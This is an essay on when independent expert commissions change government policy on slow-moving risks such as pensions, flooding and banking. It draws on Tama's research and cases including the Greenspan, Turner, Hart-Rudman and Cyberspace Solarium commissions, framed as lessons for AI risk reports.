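# When independent expert commissions change policy on slow-moving catastrophic risks, and what this means for AI risk reports

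## What expert commissions are and why governments use them for slow-moving risks

An expert commission is a temporary body that a government or legislature sets up to study a problem and report on it. At least some of its members come from outside government, and ministers and legislators are free to ignore its advice. Governments often use commissions to study dangers that build over years or decades, such as ageing populations, rising seas, a warming climate and fragile banks. Some commissions led to legal changes that lasted decades, but many changed nothing. Since 2023 governments have also commissioned reports on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, and the older commissions offer evidence on when such reports lead to action.

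### What counts as an expert commission

A body's name does not reliably show whether it is a commission. Straus (2023), in *Congressional Commissions*, a guide for members of the US Congress, notes that American law does not define the congressional commission. Some bodies with "commission" in their names are regulators with administrative powers, while others that do a commission's work are called boards, task forces or advisory panels. The political scientist Jordan Tama (2011), in *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, therefore defines a commission by its features. Under his definition, a commission is a body that Congress or the executive branch sets up for a limited time, with at least two members, one or more of them from outside government. It has only informal advisory power and must deliver a final report within four years.

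Several other institutions do work similar to that of an expert commission. A parliamentary committee consists of elected politicians who, unlike a commission, can vote on the laws that follow from their findings. A public inquiry establishes what happened in a past event, such as a rail crash or a failed military operation, and who was responsible, whereas a commission on sea-level rise has no such event to reconstruct. When a minister asks a serving official for a review, the author works for the government that will receive the result. The Stern Review on the economics of climate change was of this type, since Nicholas Stern was then a senior economist in the British Treasury. It still belongs with the true commissions because it did the same job, worked under a remit (written terms setting out what a body may examine and when it must report) and led to a published report.

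A standing scientific panel, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, has no end date. It mainly produces scientific assessments, which summarize current knowledge for governments and usually don't recommend policies. A commission normally ends by recommending policies to the government.

Some commissions can help make decisions as well as give advice. In 1988 Congress created a commission to choose which military bases to close, and bound itself to accept or reject the list as a whole so that no member could save a base in their own district or state. Tama excludes such commissions because their influence comes from a formal power that ordinary commissions lack.

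### Why elected governments put off slow-moving risks

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, the crisis researchers Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) proposed the term "creeping crisis" for a threat that develops over time and space, is foreshadowed by smaller events, and has no clear beginning or end. People may know about such a threat for years and still do little about it.

An invented example shows why. Engineers in a low-lying country expect its dikes to become inadequate in thirty years. Strengthening them would cost 1 billion a year for twenty years, or 20 billion in all. Without the work, floods would do an extra 3 billion of damage a year on average from year 31 to year 80, or 150 billion in all. Economists reduce future sums by a yearly percentage, the discount rate, to compare them with present ones. At 3 per cent, the programme costs about 15 billion in today's money and still prevents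 about 32 billion of damage.

A finance minister with a four-year term sees different figures. The work costs 4 billion before the next election and prevents no damage in that time. Delay also does no harm at first. The work takes twenty years and the damage starts in year 31, so construction can begin as late as year 11. The governments of the first two terms can therefore leave the dikes alone without making anyone worse off. The third has to start construction before the sea has done any damage, or its successors will not be able to finish in time.

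Voters seem to reinforce these incentives. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results across 3,141 US counties from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but showed no response, on average, to preparedness spending, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented more than seven dollars of damage within one election cycle and about fifteen in all. Federal spending also favoured relief. According to WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), a summary of research by Michael Bechtel, 97 per cent of federal disaster spending between 1985 and 2010 went to relief and 3 per cent to preparedness.

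Two of the possible reasons Healy and Malhotra offer bear directly on slow-moving risks. The benefit of preventive spending may arrive after the government that paid for it has left office. People also can't observe the damage that would have occurred without that spending, though they can see a relief cheque.

Other researchers think politicians misjudge the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that voters want more money for both preparedness and relief, but that legislators are still more willing to spend on relief. The two findings may be compatible, because people can favour a programme and fail to notice, when they vote, which politicians funded it. Both findings also concern hurricanes, fires and floods, which recur and remind people that the danger is real.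 Politicians who act on a pension shortfall forty years away can't rely on such reminders.

Voters' reluctance may come from doubt rather than selfishness or impatience. In an experiment on public opinion, Jacobs (2012) found that people did mark down policies whose benefits came late, largely because they doubted that the policies would work as promised over so long a period and that later politicians would keep the commitment. Impatience explained little. A trusted commission can help with such doubts by showing why a forecast is sound and, if rival parties accept its report, by making a promise more believable. It could do much less if the public simply did not care about the future.

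Some of the people with most at stake cannot vote. In the example, most of those who would escape the floods are children or not yet born when the first payment falls due. MacKenzie (2013) lists the political powerlessness of future people among the standard reasons for thinking that democracies fail at long-term problems, along with short electoral cycles and the influence of powerful groups with near-term interests. He accepts that these obstacles are real but disputes the conclusion, arguing that governments can design democratic institutions to encourage longer-term thinking.

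Coordination is also difficult. Dikes involve the ministries for water, housing, farming and finance, and a sensible official in any one of them may wait for another to act. In *Governing for the Long Term*, a history of pension policy in four countries, Jacobs (2011) identifies three hurdles to long-term investment: electoral risk, the difficulty of predicting distant effects, and a lack of institutional capacity. He traces the lack of capacity to organised interests that would rather win a larger share of today's money than trade some of it for later gains. Ageing and climate change raise all of these difficulties together, and Hale suggests in *Long Problems* that governing new technology does too.

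### Why ministers appoint commissions

Straus gives the respectable reasons for using commissions. Legislators and their staff may lack the expertise for a complex subject, and a commission can study it full time. A commission can also take up a subject that does not fit within one congressional committee's jurisdiction. Commissioners from rival parties can bargain away from daily political conflict, and those who will never stand for election can support measures that are necessary but unpopular. Well-known members also draw press attention to a neglected subject.

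For slow-moving risks, the most important reason to appoint a commission is probably to win cross-party support. If one party proposes spending 1 billion a year on dikes, its rival can promise a tax cut of the same size. That promise is harder to make when respected figures from both sides have signed the proposal. Tama even argues that commissions usually get their influence from this political credibility and seldom from specialist knowledge.

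Less creditable motives appear just as often in the literature. Straus reports the charge that legislators appoint commissions for "blame avoidance", so that they can appear to address a controversy without taking a position, then claim credit if the public likes the proposals and point to the commission if it doesn't. Lloyd Cutler, White House counsel to two American presidents, used to joke about a retiring president who advised his successor to blame the previous president in the first crisis and appoint a commission in the second.

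Tama describes a commission that President George W. Bush appointed mainly to relieve the pressure on himself in an election year. In January 2004 David Kay, who had led the American search for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, told Congress that he had found none. Within days Bush set up the commission, under Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, to examine the intelligence failure. Democrats complained that its remit left out how the White House had used the intelligence.

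Statistical work on two countries supports this reading. In *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame*, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan found that short-term blame avoidance, media attention and the government's popularity strongly influence whether British governments appoint inquiries after a crisis. In *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance* (2026), Carla Cisternas found that Chilean governments from 1990 to 2022 used commissions more when the president was unpopular and critical events were frequent, but less when those events were severe or sustained. She argues that handing authority to experts can itself become too risky.

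These studies deal with governments facing public criticism. Tama distinguishes crisis commissions, which respond to a disaster or scandal, from agenda commissions, which a government or legislature sets up without a crisis to advance a policy goal. Most commissions on slow-moving risks are agenda commissions, so the motives for appointing them differ. There is little past failure to excuse, and a minister is more likely to want others' support when announcing an unpopular measure, such as a higher pension age. Governments can also delay more easily, because the public is not waiting for an answer. American commissions have had from under six months to three years or more to report, and three years is most of a parliamentary term.

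### The policy window

A commission's timing matters because governments attend to any one problem only briefly. The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of this in 1984. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) explains that in Kingdon's account, three streams of activity run through a political system more or less independently. In one, people come to see a condition as a problem that government ought to solve. In another, specialists work out possible solutions. In the third, elections, lobbying and shifts in the public mood change the political setting. Change becomes possible when a recognised problem, a ready solution and political will coincide, which Kingdon called a policy window. He called the people who work to connect the streams policy entrepreneurs.

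Policy solutions often come before political attention, the reverse of the textbook order. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that they may have to, because attention tends to move on before anyone can consider the options from scratch. Most windows for policy change close unused. In the invented country, a storm surge that floods a neighbour's coast might put flooding on the front pages for a month. A government that already has a costed dike plan can act in that month, while one that must first ask for a plan will probably receive it after the newspapers have moved on. Much of an agenda commission's value may therefore lie in preparing a solution before a window opens.

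A disaster does not open a policy window by itself. Signé cites work by Thomas Birkland, who found that the effect of a dramatic event depends on the field it strikes, including whether organised groups are ready to use it. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis acknowledge the complaint that researchers share Kingdon's vocabulary without sharing definitions. Because the terms are so loose, an analyst can find a window behind almost any reform after the fact. The idea is more useful as a reminder to prepare early than for predicting when a government will act.

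### Three tests of a commission's effect

Signé describes a later model in which Nicole Herweg and colleagues split Kingdon's policy window in two. In the first window, a proposal reaches the agenda. In the second, vetoes and party vote counts affect whether it becomes policy. Signé also stresses that an adopted policy may fall short when officials carry it out. Judging a commission therefore means asking whether its proposals reached the agenda, became policy and were carried out effectively.

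- **Discussion.** Did the report change what people argued about? The evidence lies in whether ministers, opponents and journalists took up its figures, its terms or its list of options.
- **Adoption.** Did a government or legislature put a recommendation into law, budget or official policy? A speech welcoming the report does not count.
- **Durability.** Did officials carry the measure out, and did it survive at least one change of governing party? A government seldom repeals its own reform, so a reform meets its first serious trial when its opponents take office. The twenty-year dike programme would have to get through five four-year terms.

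A report can prompt discussion without its recommendations being adopted, and whether it seems successful can depend on when it is judged. Tama gives the example of the Hart-Rudman Commission on American national security, which had little effect before the attacks of 11 September 2001 but afterwards helped shape the new Department of Homeland Security.

### Would the policy have come anyway?

A commission can pass all three tests without having caused the change. The pressure that leads a minister to appoint a commission may also be enough to produce a reform without one. A minister may choose members who are likely to endorse a decision already half made. Commissioners also borrow ideas that specialists have promoted for years. Thomas Wolanin, whose work Tama reviews, traced the American government's response to ninety-nine commissions and found that the executive or Congress acted on an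 important recommendation from roughly half of them. His finding does not establish how many of those actions would have happened anyway.

The best evidence that commissions change policy comes from cases where the government was not already moving in the commission's direction. Although its origins were political, Robb and Silberman's commission proposed merging the national security work of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) into a single service and creating a national security division in the Justice Department. The FBI's director opposed the first proposal, and Justice Department officials disagreed among themselves about the second. Tama found that the White House had not considered an overhaul on that scale before the report. Bush overruled the objectors, and both changes were in place within a year. One Justice Department official told Tama that the changes "wouldn't have happened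 but for the commission."

Such testimony is valuable but limited, because officials who lost an argument may prefer to credit an outside panel rather than an internal rival. The missing weapons had also made some intelligence reform likely, so the commission's clearest contribution was to decide which reform. Commissions more often influence a policy's timing or form than cause the policy to exist, and that influence is easier to demonstrate. Their effect is even harder to judge for slow-moving risks, because demographic change or rising water may eventually force any government to respond. The useful question is often how many years sooner a government acted because of a commission.

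The relevant evidence for each case below is what the government had planned before the body reported, who objected, and how closely the eventual measure followed the recommendations. All the cases except the Stern Review are commissions in the strict sense.

| Body | Country | Years at work | Problem | Who appointed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenspan Commission (National Commission on Social Security Reform) | United States | 1981–1983 | A public pension fund close to running out of money | President Ronald Reagan, by executive order |
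| Turner Commission (Pensions Commission) | United Kingdom | 2002–2006 | Longer lives and too little saving for retirement | Tony Blair's Labour government |
| Stern Review | United Kingdom | 2005–2006 | The economic cost of climate change | Gordon Brown, as Chancellor of the Exchequer (finance minister) |
| Delta Committee | Netherlands | 2007–2008 | Flood risk as the sea rises | The Dutch cabinet |
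| Vickers Commission (Independent Commission on Banking) | United Kingdom | 2010–2011 | Banks whose collapse would land on taxpayers | The Conservative–Liberal Democrat coalition government |

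## Deciding whether to set up a commission, and on what terms

A government considering a commission needs a realistic idea of how often governments act on commissions' advice and which early choices make that more likely. Nearly all the systematic evidence comes from the United States, and most of it concerns national security. This evidence is discouraging for slow-moving risks, because panels seem to do best after a disaster or a scandal, and risks such as sea-level rise or population ageing seldom produce one in time.

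### How often governments take the advice

The common view in Washington is that commissions bury issues. Tama quotes a newspaper reporter who wrote that you could bury something in the capital either by digging a hole or by appointing an advisory commission. As a candidate in 2008, Barack Obama mocked the idea of a commission on the financial crisis as an old Washington stunt, but two years later he appointed one on the national debt. Scholars have been nearly as harsh. Mark Fenster put the influence of commissions somewhere between marginal and nil. Kenneth Kitts studied five national security panels and found that they helped presidents deflect criticism and keep control of policy. In *Commission the Truth*, a review of Kitts's book, Holland writes that presidents hope such panels will get them through political storms, or at least shelter them.

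Counting how often governments act on commissions' advice gives a less bleak picture. Wolanin found that about half of commissions saw action on an important recommendation, but a panel with thirty proposals could meet that standard with one. Tama (2011) counted recommendations instead. In *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, the statistical chapter of his book, he examined all fifty-one American panels that reported on national security between 1981 and 2006. For each panel he identified the recommendations its report stressed most and checked whether the government had adopted each one fully, partly or not at all within two years. He also interviewed 209 commissioners, staff and officials, who rated a panel's effect on policy from one (none) to five (very large). He then used regressions to test which features of a panel went with more influence, and eight case studies of terrorism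 panels to trace how that influence worked.

Tama later extended the data to fifty-five panels, and *What Makes Commissions Successful* (Tama and Kirchhoff 2019), a memo to the US government's commission on artificial intelligence and national security, gives the adoption rates. For crisis commissions, which are set up after a disaster or scandal, the government adopted 56 per cent of key recommendations in full, 15 per cent in part and 29 per cent not at all. For agenda commissions, the figures were 31, 17 and 52 per cent. The 56 per cent for crisis commissions is slightly higher than the "about half" that other writers quote.

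An agenda commission that puts ten proposals at the front of its report can therefore expect a government to adopt about three, partly adopt one or two more and ignore five. Tama and Kirchhoff add that results varied widely around this average. Some agenda commissions changed nothing, while the best did about as well as important crisis commissions.

### What the more successful panels had in common

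In *Implications and the Effort to End the Iraq War*, the closing chapter of his book, Tama (2011) reports that statistical tests supported his expectation that panels have more influence when the executive branch appoints them and when their remit is narrow, as well as when there is a crisis.

He explains the first mostly by speed. A president can create a panel with a directive, whereas Congress must pass a law and then wait for its leaders to choose members, by which time public attention may have moved on. Congressional panels also tend to be more polarised and so take longer to agree. Even so, Tama (2011), in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*, counted forty-five new national security panels since 1993, of which Congress had established twenty-nine.

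A narrow remit makes unanimity easier, gives fewer agencies and interest groups something to lose, and lets commissioners campaign for a few proposals instead of many. William Webster, who chaired a broad commission on federal law enforcement, blamed its lack of influence on not having "one big recommendation to get people's attention".

In Tama's theory, unanimity matters because politicians agree after a shock that something must change but not on what. A single proposal backed by respected figures from both parties gives them a point to converge on, which bargaining scholars call a focal point. If some members dissent, opponents can rally around their rival proposal. More than two-thirds of the panels Tama studied issued unanimous reports.

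The members also have to promote their recommendations. Harold Brown, who co-led a 1996 commission on the intelligence agencies, told Tama that getting anything through Congress takes "a full-court press with lots of media exposure", and admitted he had not tried. The 9/11 Commission kept lobbying with private money after it formally closed.

Two panels that followed al-Qaeda's August 1998 bombings of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania illustrate the pattern. The State Department's own panel, under Admiral William Crowe, prompted important improvements in embassy security. Congress's National Commission on Terrorism, under Paul Bremer, reported in 2000 on a much wider subject, and the government adopted none of its principal recommendations over the next year and a half. We can't tell from this comparison whether the appointing body or the breadth of the remit made the difference,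 because the panels differed in both.

These features also do not determine a commission's impact. The 9/11 Commission had a broad remit from Congress but earned the highest impact rating of the fifty-one commissions, 4.61 out of five against a median of 2.95. Tama concluded that much depends on how the commissioners do their work.

### How far to trust the findings

Another political scientist, Amy Zegart, was much gloomier. For *Spying Blind* (2007), her book on American intelligence before the 2001 attacks, she collected twelve studies from the preceding decade that urged reform of intelligence or counterterrorism. They made 514 recommendations, 340 of them about intelligence. Zegart (2007) says in *9/11*, a blog post about the book, that 268 of the 340, or 79 per cent, produced no action before September 2001. Agencies fully implemented 35, most of which were calls for further study.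 She thinks the ignored advice was good, because 84 per cent of the proposals concerned four weaknesses that investigators blamed after the attacks, such as agencies' failure to share information.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Only six of Zegart's twelve studies came from commissions of the kind discussed here. Think tanks wrote three of the others, and government bodies wrote three. She counted every intelligence proposal, whereas Tama counted only those that a report stressed. In a 2012 exchange with reviewers of his book (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues 2012, *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*), Tama added that Zegart asked whether agencies had implemented a proposal, which is a stricter test than adoption, and that her decade contained no crisis large enough to force the government to act. Both scholars, then, found that most proposals fail without such pressure.

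Adoption of a commission's proposals is a weak measure of success for anyone who wants lasting protection. The 9/11 Commission's main proposal was a single director over all the intelligence agencies. Congress created the post in 2004 but withheld much of the power over budgets and staff that the commissioners had wanted. It also created a board to protect privacy and civil liberties, which one of the reviewers, Glenn Hastedt, described eight years later as virtually invisible. Tama replied that reforms are usually carried out after a commission has disbanded, so its members cannot control the process, and that persuading a government to adopt anything is remarkable for a body with no formal power. That is a fair defence of the commissioners, but a minister considering a commission still needs to know whether adopted reforms were carried out.

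The impact ratings are less secure than the adoption counts. Another reviewer, Loch Johnson, pointed out that some are based on only two interviews, and that the median number is six. Bremer's commission scored 3.08, above the median score, even though the government adopted none of its main proposals. Harold Brown's intelligence commission scored only 2.78, but Johnson, who had worked for it, thought it had changed a good deal behind the scenes. Tama answered that officials would have taken such influence into account in their ratings. *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (Tama 2013), the published dataset, reports a response rate of 79 per cent. That is high for this kind of work, but it does not make the ratings from only two or three people more reliable.

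A harder problem is that governments do not appoint commissions at random. In 1983 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, sponsored a panel on the bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut partly to advance reforms he already favoured. Ministers may likewise give narrow remits to commissions on problems that are already close to a solution, which would make narrow remits look more effective than they are. Tama's regressions control for the differences he could measure, but fifty-one cases are too few to support many controls.

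The crisis finding is the one most affected by what governments would have done without a commission. Suppose, with invented figures, that they would have adopted 40 per cent of the same proposals anyway after a disaster, and 10 per cent in quiet times. Tama's adoption rates of 56 and 31 per cent would then mean that the panels added 16 percentage points after a disaster and 21 in quiet times, so the quiet-time panels would have been more useful despite their lower adoption rate. Nobody knows the true figures, because Tama and Wolanin both studied only problems that had received a commission.

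The gap between 56 and 31 per cent is therefore a poor reason to refuse a commission on a slow-moving risk, because the minister cannot choose to have a crisis. The choice is between a commission with perhaps a one-in-three chance of success on each main proposal and whatever would happen without one, which for most long-term dangers is further delay.

Tama expects the crisis pattern he found in national security to hold for domestic issues and for other countries, but he gives a reason to expect lower rates. Changing taxes or pensions affects nearly every household, so it provokes stronger opposition than reorganising an intelligence agency, which has little effect on most of them. The domestic record is mixed. *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion*, an article by Tama in Good Authority, credits commissions with influencing the creation of the Federal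 Reserve, the American central bank, and with helping to end conscription. It also lists failures, including a commission that President George W. Bush appointed to promote private accounts in Social Security, the public pension system. That commission had two of the advantages in Tama's data, since it came from the executive and had a clear purpose, but it won no Democratic support, probably because Democrats never regarded it as independent.

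Lyndon Johnson's commission on urban riots, chaired by Governor Otto Kerner, failed in another way. Its 1968 report blamed white racism for the conditions in black neighbourhoods. The report was widely discussed, sold more than two million copies and embarrassed Johnson, but it led to no significant change in policy. It also shows that a president who appoints a commission to bury an issue may draw attention to it instead.

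### Reports that wait for a crisis

For slow-moving risks, a report written in quiet times can have its effect later, as the Hart-Rudman Commission's did. The commission, formally the US Commission on National Security/21st Century, was known by the names of its chairmen, the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman. Its final report, in January 2001, made fifty recommendations and warned on its first page that a direct attack on American soil was likely within twenty-five years. The *New York Times* ran no article on the warning at the time, and President Bush and Vice President Cheney declined a briefing.

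After the September attacks, journalists went back to the report, and Senator Joseph Lieberman called Hart and Rudman to testify before the committee he chaired. He then introduced a bill that followed their main proposal, a single agency for homeland security. The Department of Homeland Security was created in November 2002, with about 180,000 employees from some twenty-two organisations. A congressional aide told Tama that the department wouldn't exist if the commission hadn't.

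The aide's account isn't proof, and a government under that much pressure would surely have reorganised something. But the claim is stronger than usual here because Tama, who says that most commissions repackage others' proposals, treats the homeland security agency as the commission's own idea. Lieberman had shown no keen interest in the agency before the attacks. Tama said in the roundtable that a commission needs a champion inside government, and used Lieberman to show that the champion can emerge after the report.

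The department was created twenty-two months after the report, which happened to fall just inside Tama's two-year limit. Had the attacks come in 2004, Tama would have counted the proposal as a failure. Two-year counts probably undervalue agenda commissions, because the occasion for some of their proposals has not yet come when the count ends. Hastedt, for example, traces the idea of a director of national intelligence back at least to an official report of 1971, thirty-three years before Congress created the post.

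Hart and Rudman's report shaped the response to an attack that it had not helped to prevent. Waiting for a disaster is a problem when the danger is slow-moving. If the country with the ageing dikes acts on a plan only after its first great flood, it will start twenty years too late, because the work takes that long. An unused report helps only if a smaller shock, such as a storm surge on a neighbour's coast, arrives while there is still time to act. Its cost estimates and forecasts also go out of date in the meantime. A commission that expects to wait should therefore either make a proposal simple enough to remain useful when the numbers are old, as "create one agency" was, or arrange for somebody to keep the figures current.

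### Winning adoption without a crisis

Some panels win support without a crisis. The Dutch government backed the Delta Committee in 2008 without a flood to prompt it. In the United States the best recent example is the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in its defence authorisation act for 2019 to propose a national strategy against cyberattacks. By Tama's criteria it was unlikely to succeed, because it originated in Congress, covered a broad subject and did not follow a particular crisis.

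*Recipe for Success* (2025) describes how the Cyberspace Solarium Commission worked. It was published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that houses the commission's successor project. By FDD's count, the government had at least partly implemented 58 per cent of the commission's eighty-two recommendations within two years of its March 2020 report. The equivalent figure for agenda commissions in Tama's data is 48 per cent, which covers only the proposals each panel stressed most.

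The staff set out from the start to produce legislation. They turned fifty-four of the eighty-two recommendations into more than 250 pages of draft law that members of Congress could use at once. Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, so the commission had a reliable way to get provisions passed, and some of the commissioners sat on the committees that wrote the act. Nine months after the report, the next act included twenty-two of the provisions. The staff also drew on over 300 interviews, and the executive director, Mark Montgomery, estimated that about 30 per cent of the proposals came from talks with people outside government.

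Four of the fourteen commissioners came from the executive branch. Suzanne Spaulding, another member, said commissions usually work in secret and then hand their reports to departments that have never seen them. The departments spend months on a reply, and by then the administration is usually over. On this commission, officials had already argued over the drafts, so they had less to object to at the end. Including officials makes a commission somewhat less independent, and a government that is part of the problem could use its seats to soften the findings.

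Luck and subject matter also helped the commission. The pandemic disrupted lobbying in 2020, and Montgomery recalled that legislators who needed material for a defence bill could use text the commission had already drafted. Few politicians held fixed positions on cybersecurity, so there was no party line to defend. A commission on pensions or climate policy would need to persuade people who had already taken sides, and having draft bills ready would not do that.

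The early success did not hold up completely either. FDD's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025) put the share of fully implemented recommendations at about 35 per cent, down from 48 per cent a year earlier. The decline is more believable because FDD has an interest in the commission's reputation. FDD's other paper, published the same month, said that three-quarters had been implemented, which must rest on a looser definition. Ministers who hear that a government has "implemented" most of a report should ask who made the assessment and how they defined implementation.

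### Who sits on the panel and how it votes

Admirers of commissions usually cite the Greenspan Commission of 1981 to 1983. Social Security faced a near-term shortfall, and neither party wanted to be the first to propose higher taxes or lower benefits. Tama credits the panel, led by the economist Alan Greenspan, with giving Ronald Reagan's White House and the Democrats in Congress the political cover to reach a compromise. Participants say the deal itself was made in private talks with the White House, not in the commission's meetings.

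On that account, the commission gave the two sides a respectable way to present an agreement they had reached elsewhere, and afterwards each could point to a bipartisan panel. It did not find the solution or persuade them to accept it. That was useful, but it depended on both sides already needing a deal, which they did in 1983 because the fund had a date on which it would run short. Ageing is a very slow risk, but the fund's finances had turned it into a deadline. A minister facing a danger with no such date will get much less help from the Greenspan example than its reputation suggests.

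In 2010, by contrast, President Obama's National Commission on Fiscal Responsibility and Reform, led by former senator Alan Simpson and Erskine Bowles, proposed spending cuts and tax increases to reduce the national debt. Its rules required 14 of the 18 members to support the plan before the commission could formally recommend it, but only 11 did. Any five members could block the plan. Twelve were sitting members of Congress, so even with the support of all six outsiders, the plan would have needed eight legislators' votes.

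Opinions differ on how badly the commission did. Charles Blahous, who had directed an earlier presidential commission, thought that an 11–7 vote for a bold and controversial package surpassed all reasonable expectations. Tama blamed the divided result on the sitting legislators, who faced the same party pressures on the commission as off it, and said that Obama would have done better to appoint respected former members of Congress. There was also no sense of crisis about the debt. Tama's *In Defense of Blue-Ribbon Commissions* adds that critics on the left called it the "cat food commission", saying its pension changes would leave retired people eating pet food, and that this criticism was probably one reason Obama never fully embraced it.

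Many commission proposals that are not adopted at first are never adopted. For a while the Simpson-Bowles plan looked as if it might be taken up after a delay, as Hart-Rudman's proposals were. In March 2011 sixty-four senators signed a letter in favour of measures along its lines, and Obama's own proposals that April borrowed heavily from it. Tama wrote that year that it was too early to call the commission a failure. Ten years later he listed it among the commissions that had failed, with little support from either party.

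Requiring 14 votes out of 18 had a sound purpose, since that much support would have shown Congress that both parties could accept a proposal, and a bare majority would not have. But a high threshold works only if the members are free to compromise. Obama appointed mostly serving politicians, which gave the power to block proposals to people whose parties would reward them for using it.

A crisis does not make up for a badly designed commission. Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2009 to examine the causes of the crash. Democratic leaders chose six of its ten members and Republican leaders chose four. The commission interviewed more than 700 witnesses, missed its legal deadline, and adopted its report by six votes to four along party lines. Peter Wallison, one of the Republican appointees, later called the outcome a foregone conclusion. Congress had not asked for recommendations,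 and its main reform of financial regulation, the Dodd-Frank Act, became law in 2010, before the report came out. A survey of congressional commissions on the legal website Just Security found no sign that the inquiry had much influence on the government's immediate response.

The 9/11 Commission also had ten members, but the parties chose five each, and nobody in public office could serve. The commissioners could issue a subpoena, an order to testify or hand over documents, only if the chair and vice-chair agreed or six members voted for it, so neither party could do it alone. Over eighteen months the members came to trust one another. When the attorney general, a Republican, blamed one of the Democratic commissioners for earlier failures, her Republican colleagues defended her. Slade Gorton, one of them, said that he and others had chosen not to write minority opinions because dissent would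 have weakened the report.

On a subject that divides the parties, a few sitting legislators may be useful on a commission as champions, but a majority of them is likely to reproduce the legislature's own deadlock. James Baker, the former secretary of state who co-chaired a later panel on the Iraq war, thought it helped to have "has-beens" on commissions because they had no political agenda. The Solarium Commission seems to contradict him, since its sitting legislators were among its greatest assets. But they were only four of its fourteen members, its subject did not divide the parties, and they could take its proposals to committees on which they already sat. The British Pensions Commission avoided the risk of deadlock by having only three members, from business, the trade unions and academic life.

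### What the remit should settle

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's remit did not ask for proposals or set a reporting date early enough for them to affect policy, and any panel needs both. For a slow-moving risk, the date that matters is more often an election or a budget than the end of public interest. Tama's case for executive appointment rests largely on speed, so it is weaker when there is no imminent deadline for influencing policy. If successive governments will have to manage the risk, there is some reason to let opposition leaders choose some of the members, even if that takes longer. The remit should still prevent delays in setting up the commission. According to Montgomery, many commissions spend twelve to eighteen months on hiring and offices, which should take two months. That is up to half of a three-year timetable.

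The right breadth for the remit is harder to settle. Tama's statistics support a narrow one, yet Tama and Kirchhoff advised the American commission on AI to adopt a wide framing from the outset, because one of the most important things a commission can do is take a longer view than the government does. A panel on dikes that may not discuss where people build houses will miss much of the problem, but one that may discuss everything from farming to tax will probably finish late and satisfy few people. A government could let the commissioners examine every cause of the danger but require them to propose only a few measures that named ministries could carry out. None of the studies has tested this arrangement, although it fits what Tama found about the number of recommendations. His data gave no clear evidence that shorter lists do better, but journalists and legislators rarely discuss more than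 a handful of recommendations, so the commissioners need to decide which ones to emphasise.

The remit can also provide for follow-up after the report. Members of the 9/11 Commission raised private money to publish report cards on the government's progress, and the Solarium Commission's successor still publishes such assessments each year. Both relied on volunteers and donors. A commission on a danger thirty years away needs follow-up more than either of them did, but a shocked public is less likely to pay for it. A government that means to act can include the money in the original budget, before anyone knows what the commission will recommend.

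## Agreeing the facts before proposing remedies: the UK Pensions Commission of 2002 to 2006

The UK Pensions Commission, better known as the Turner Commission after its chair, Adair Turner, dealt with a danger that had no deadline, unlike the American Social Security shortfall of 1983. The commissioners found no immediate pensions crisis, but they found that the system would leave each generation of pensioners further behind people still at work. Part of the government distrusted the commission from the start, but ministers accepted most of its proposals in May 2006, about six months after it published them.

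### A remit that left out the state pension

In 2002 most British pensioners lived on a state pension and, if they had one, a private pension arranged through an employer. Both were weakening. The basic State Pension had risen with prices instead of earnings since Margaret Thatcher's first government, so it had fallen steadily behind wages. Gordon Brown, the Chancellor, responded to the resulting poverty with means-tested payments, which go only to people on low incomes. Companies were closing their final-salary schemes, which promise a pension based on pay and years of service.

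The fullest account of the commission's work is *Pensions Commission policy reunion* (2010), the record of a seminar held by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, at which commissioners, officials and a former minister reviewed the events. The participants recalled that no department was responsible for policy on income in old age as a whole, and that the government had little data on the size of the problem.

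Tony Blair, the prime minister, wanted to take pensions out of party politics, but he and Brown could not agree on what to do. *Lessons for the government's 'revived' Pensions Commission* (Rutter, Davies and Tetlow) describes the commission as their way of postponing the argument. The Treasury agreed to it only on the condition that it left the state pension alone. The terms published in December 2002 therefore covered private pensions and long-term saving. The commission was to consider whether there was a case for "moving beyond the current voluntarist approach", the policy of encouraging people to save without requiring them to.

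The commission nevertheless secured the right to consider "the impact of the state pension on private savings", which was enough to let it examine the state pension itself. People who expect means-tested help in old age have less reason to save, because the state may reduce that help if they do. Explaining why people save too little therefore requires looking at the state pension and the benefits that top it up.

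The compromise also put the final report well after the 2005 general election. At the time, people saw this as a way to put off dealing with pensions.

### Three commissioners and six analysts

The first plan was to appoint one commissioner, while the Treasury pushed for a large panel. The government settled on three, a number participants later attributed to luck. Blair, Brown and the work and pensions secretary each nominated a member, so Brown, as Chancellor, could hardly dismiss the commission as under the prime minister's control. Turner had run the Confederation of British Industry (CBI), the main employers' organisation, and worked for the consultancy McKinsey. John Hills was an academic expert on tax and welfare at the London School of Economics. Jeannie Drake came from the trade unions. Neither Turner nor Hills had focused on pensions before.

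The commission had only six analysts, most of them from the Department for Work and Pensions, and its secretary kept his post there as head of analysis. Even so, the commission and the department kept their work strictly separate. The department set up a second team to advise ministers on the findings, and that team had to guess what they would be. Ministers saw each draft only after it had gone to the printers. Participants thought this protected both sides, since ministers could not ask for changes and did not have to answer for a text they had never negotiated.

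Keeping ministers out of the Turner Commission gave it a reputation for independence, which grew when it became known that parts of the government disliked its findings. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission later took nearly the opposite approach and included officials among its members. For a proposal that has to outlast the ministers who receive it, a reputation for independence is probably more useful than officials' early agreement.

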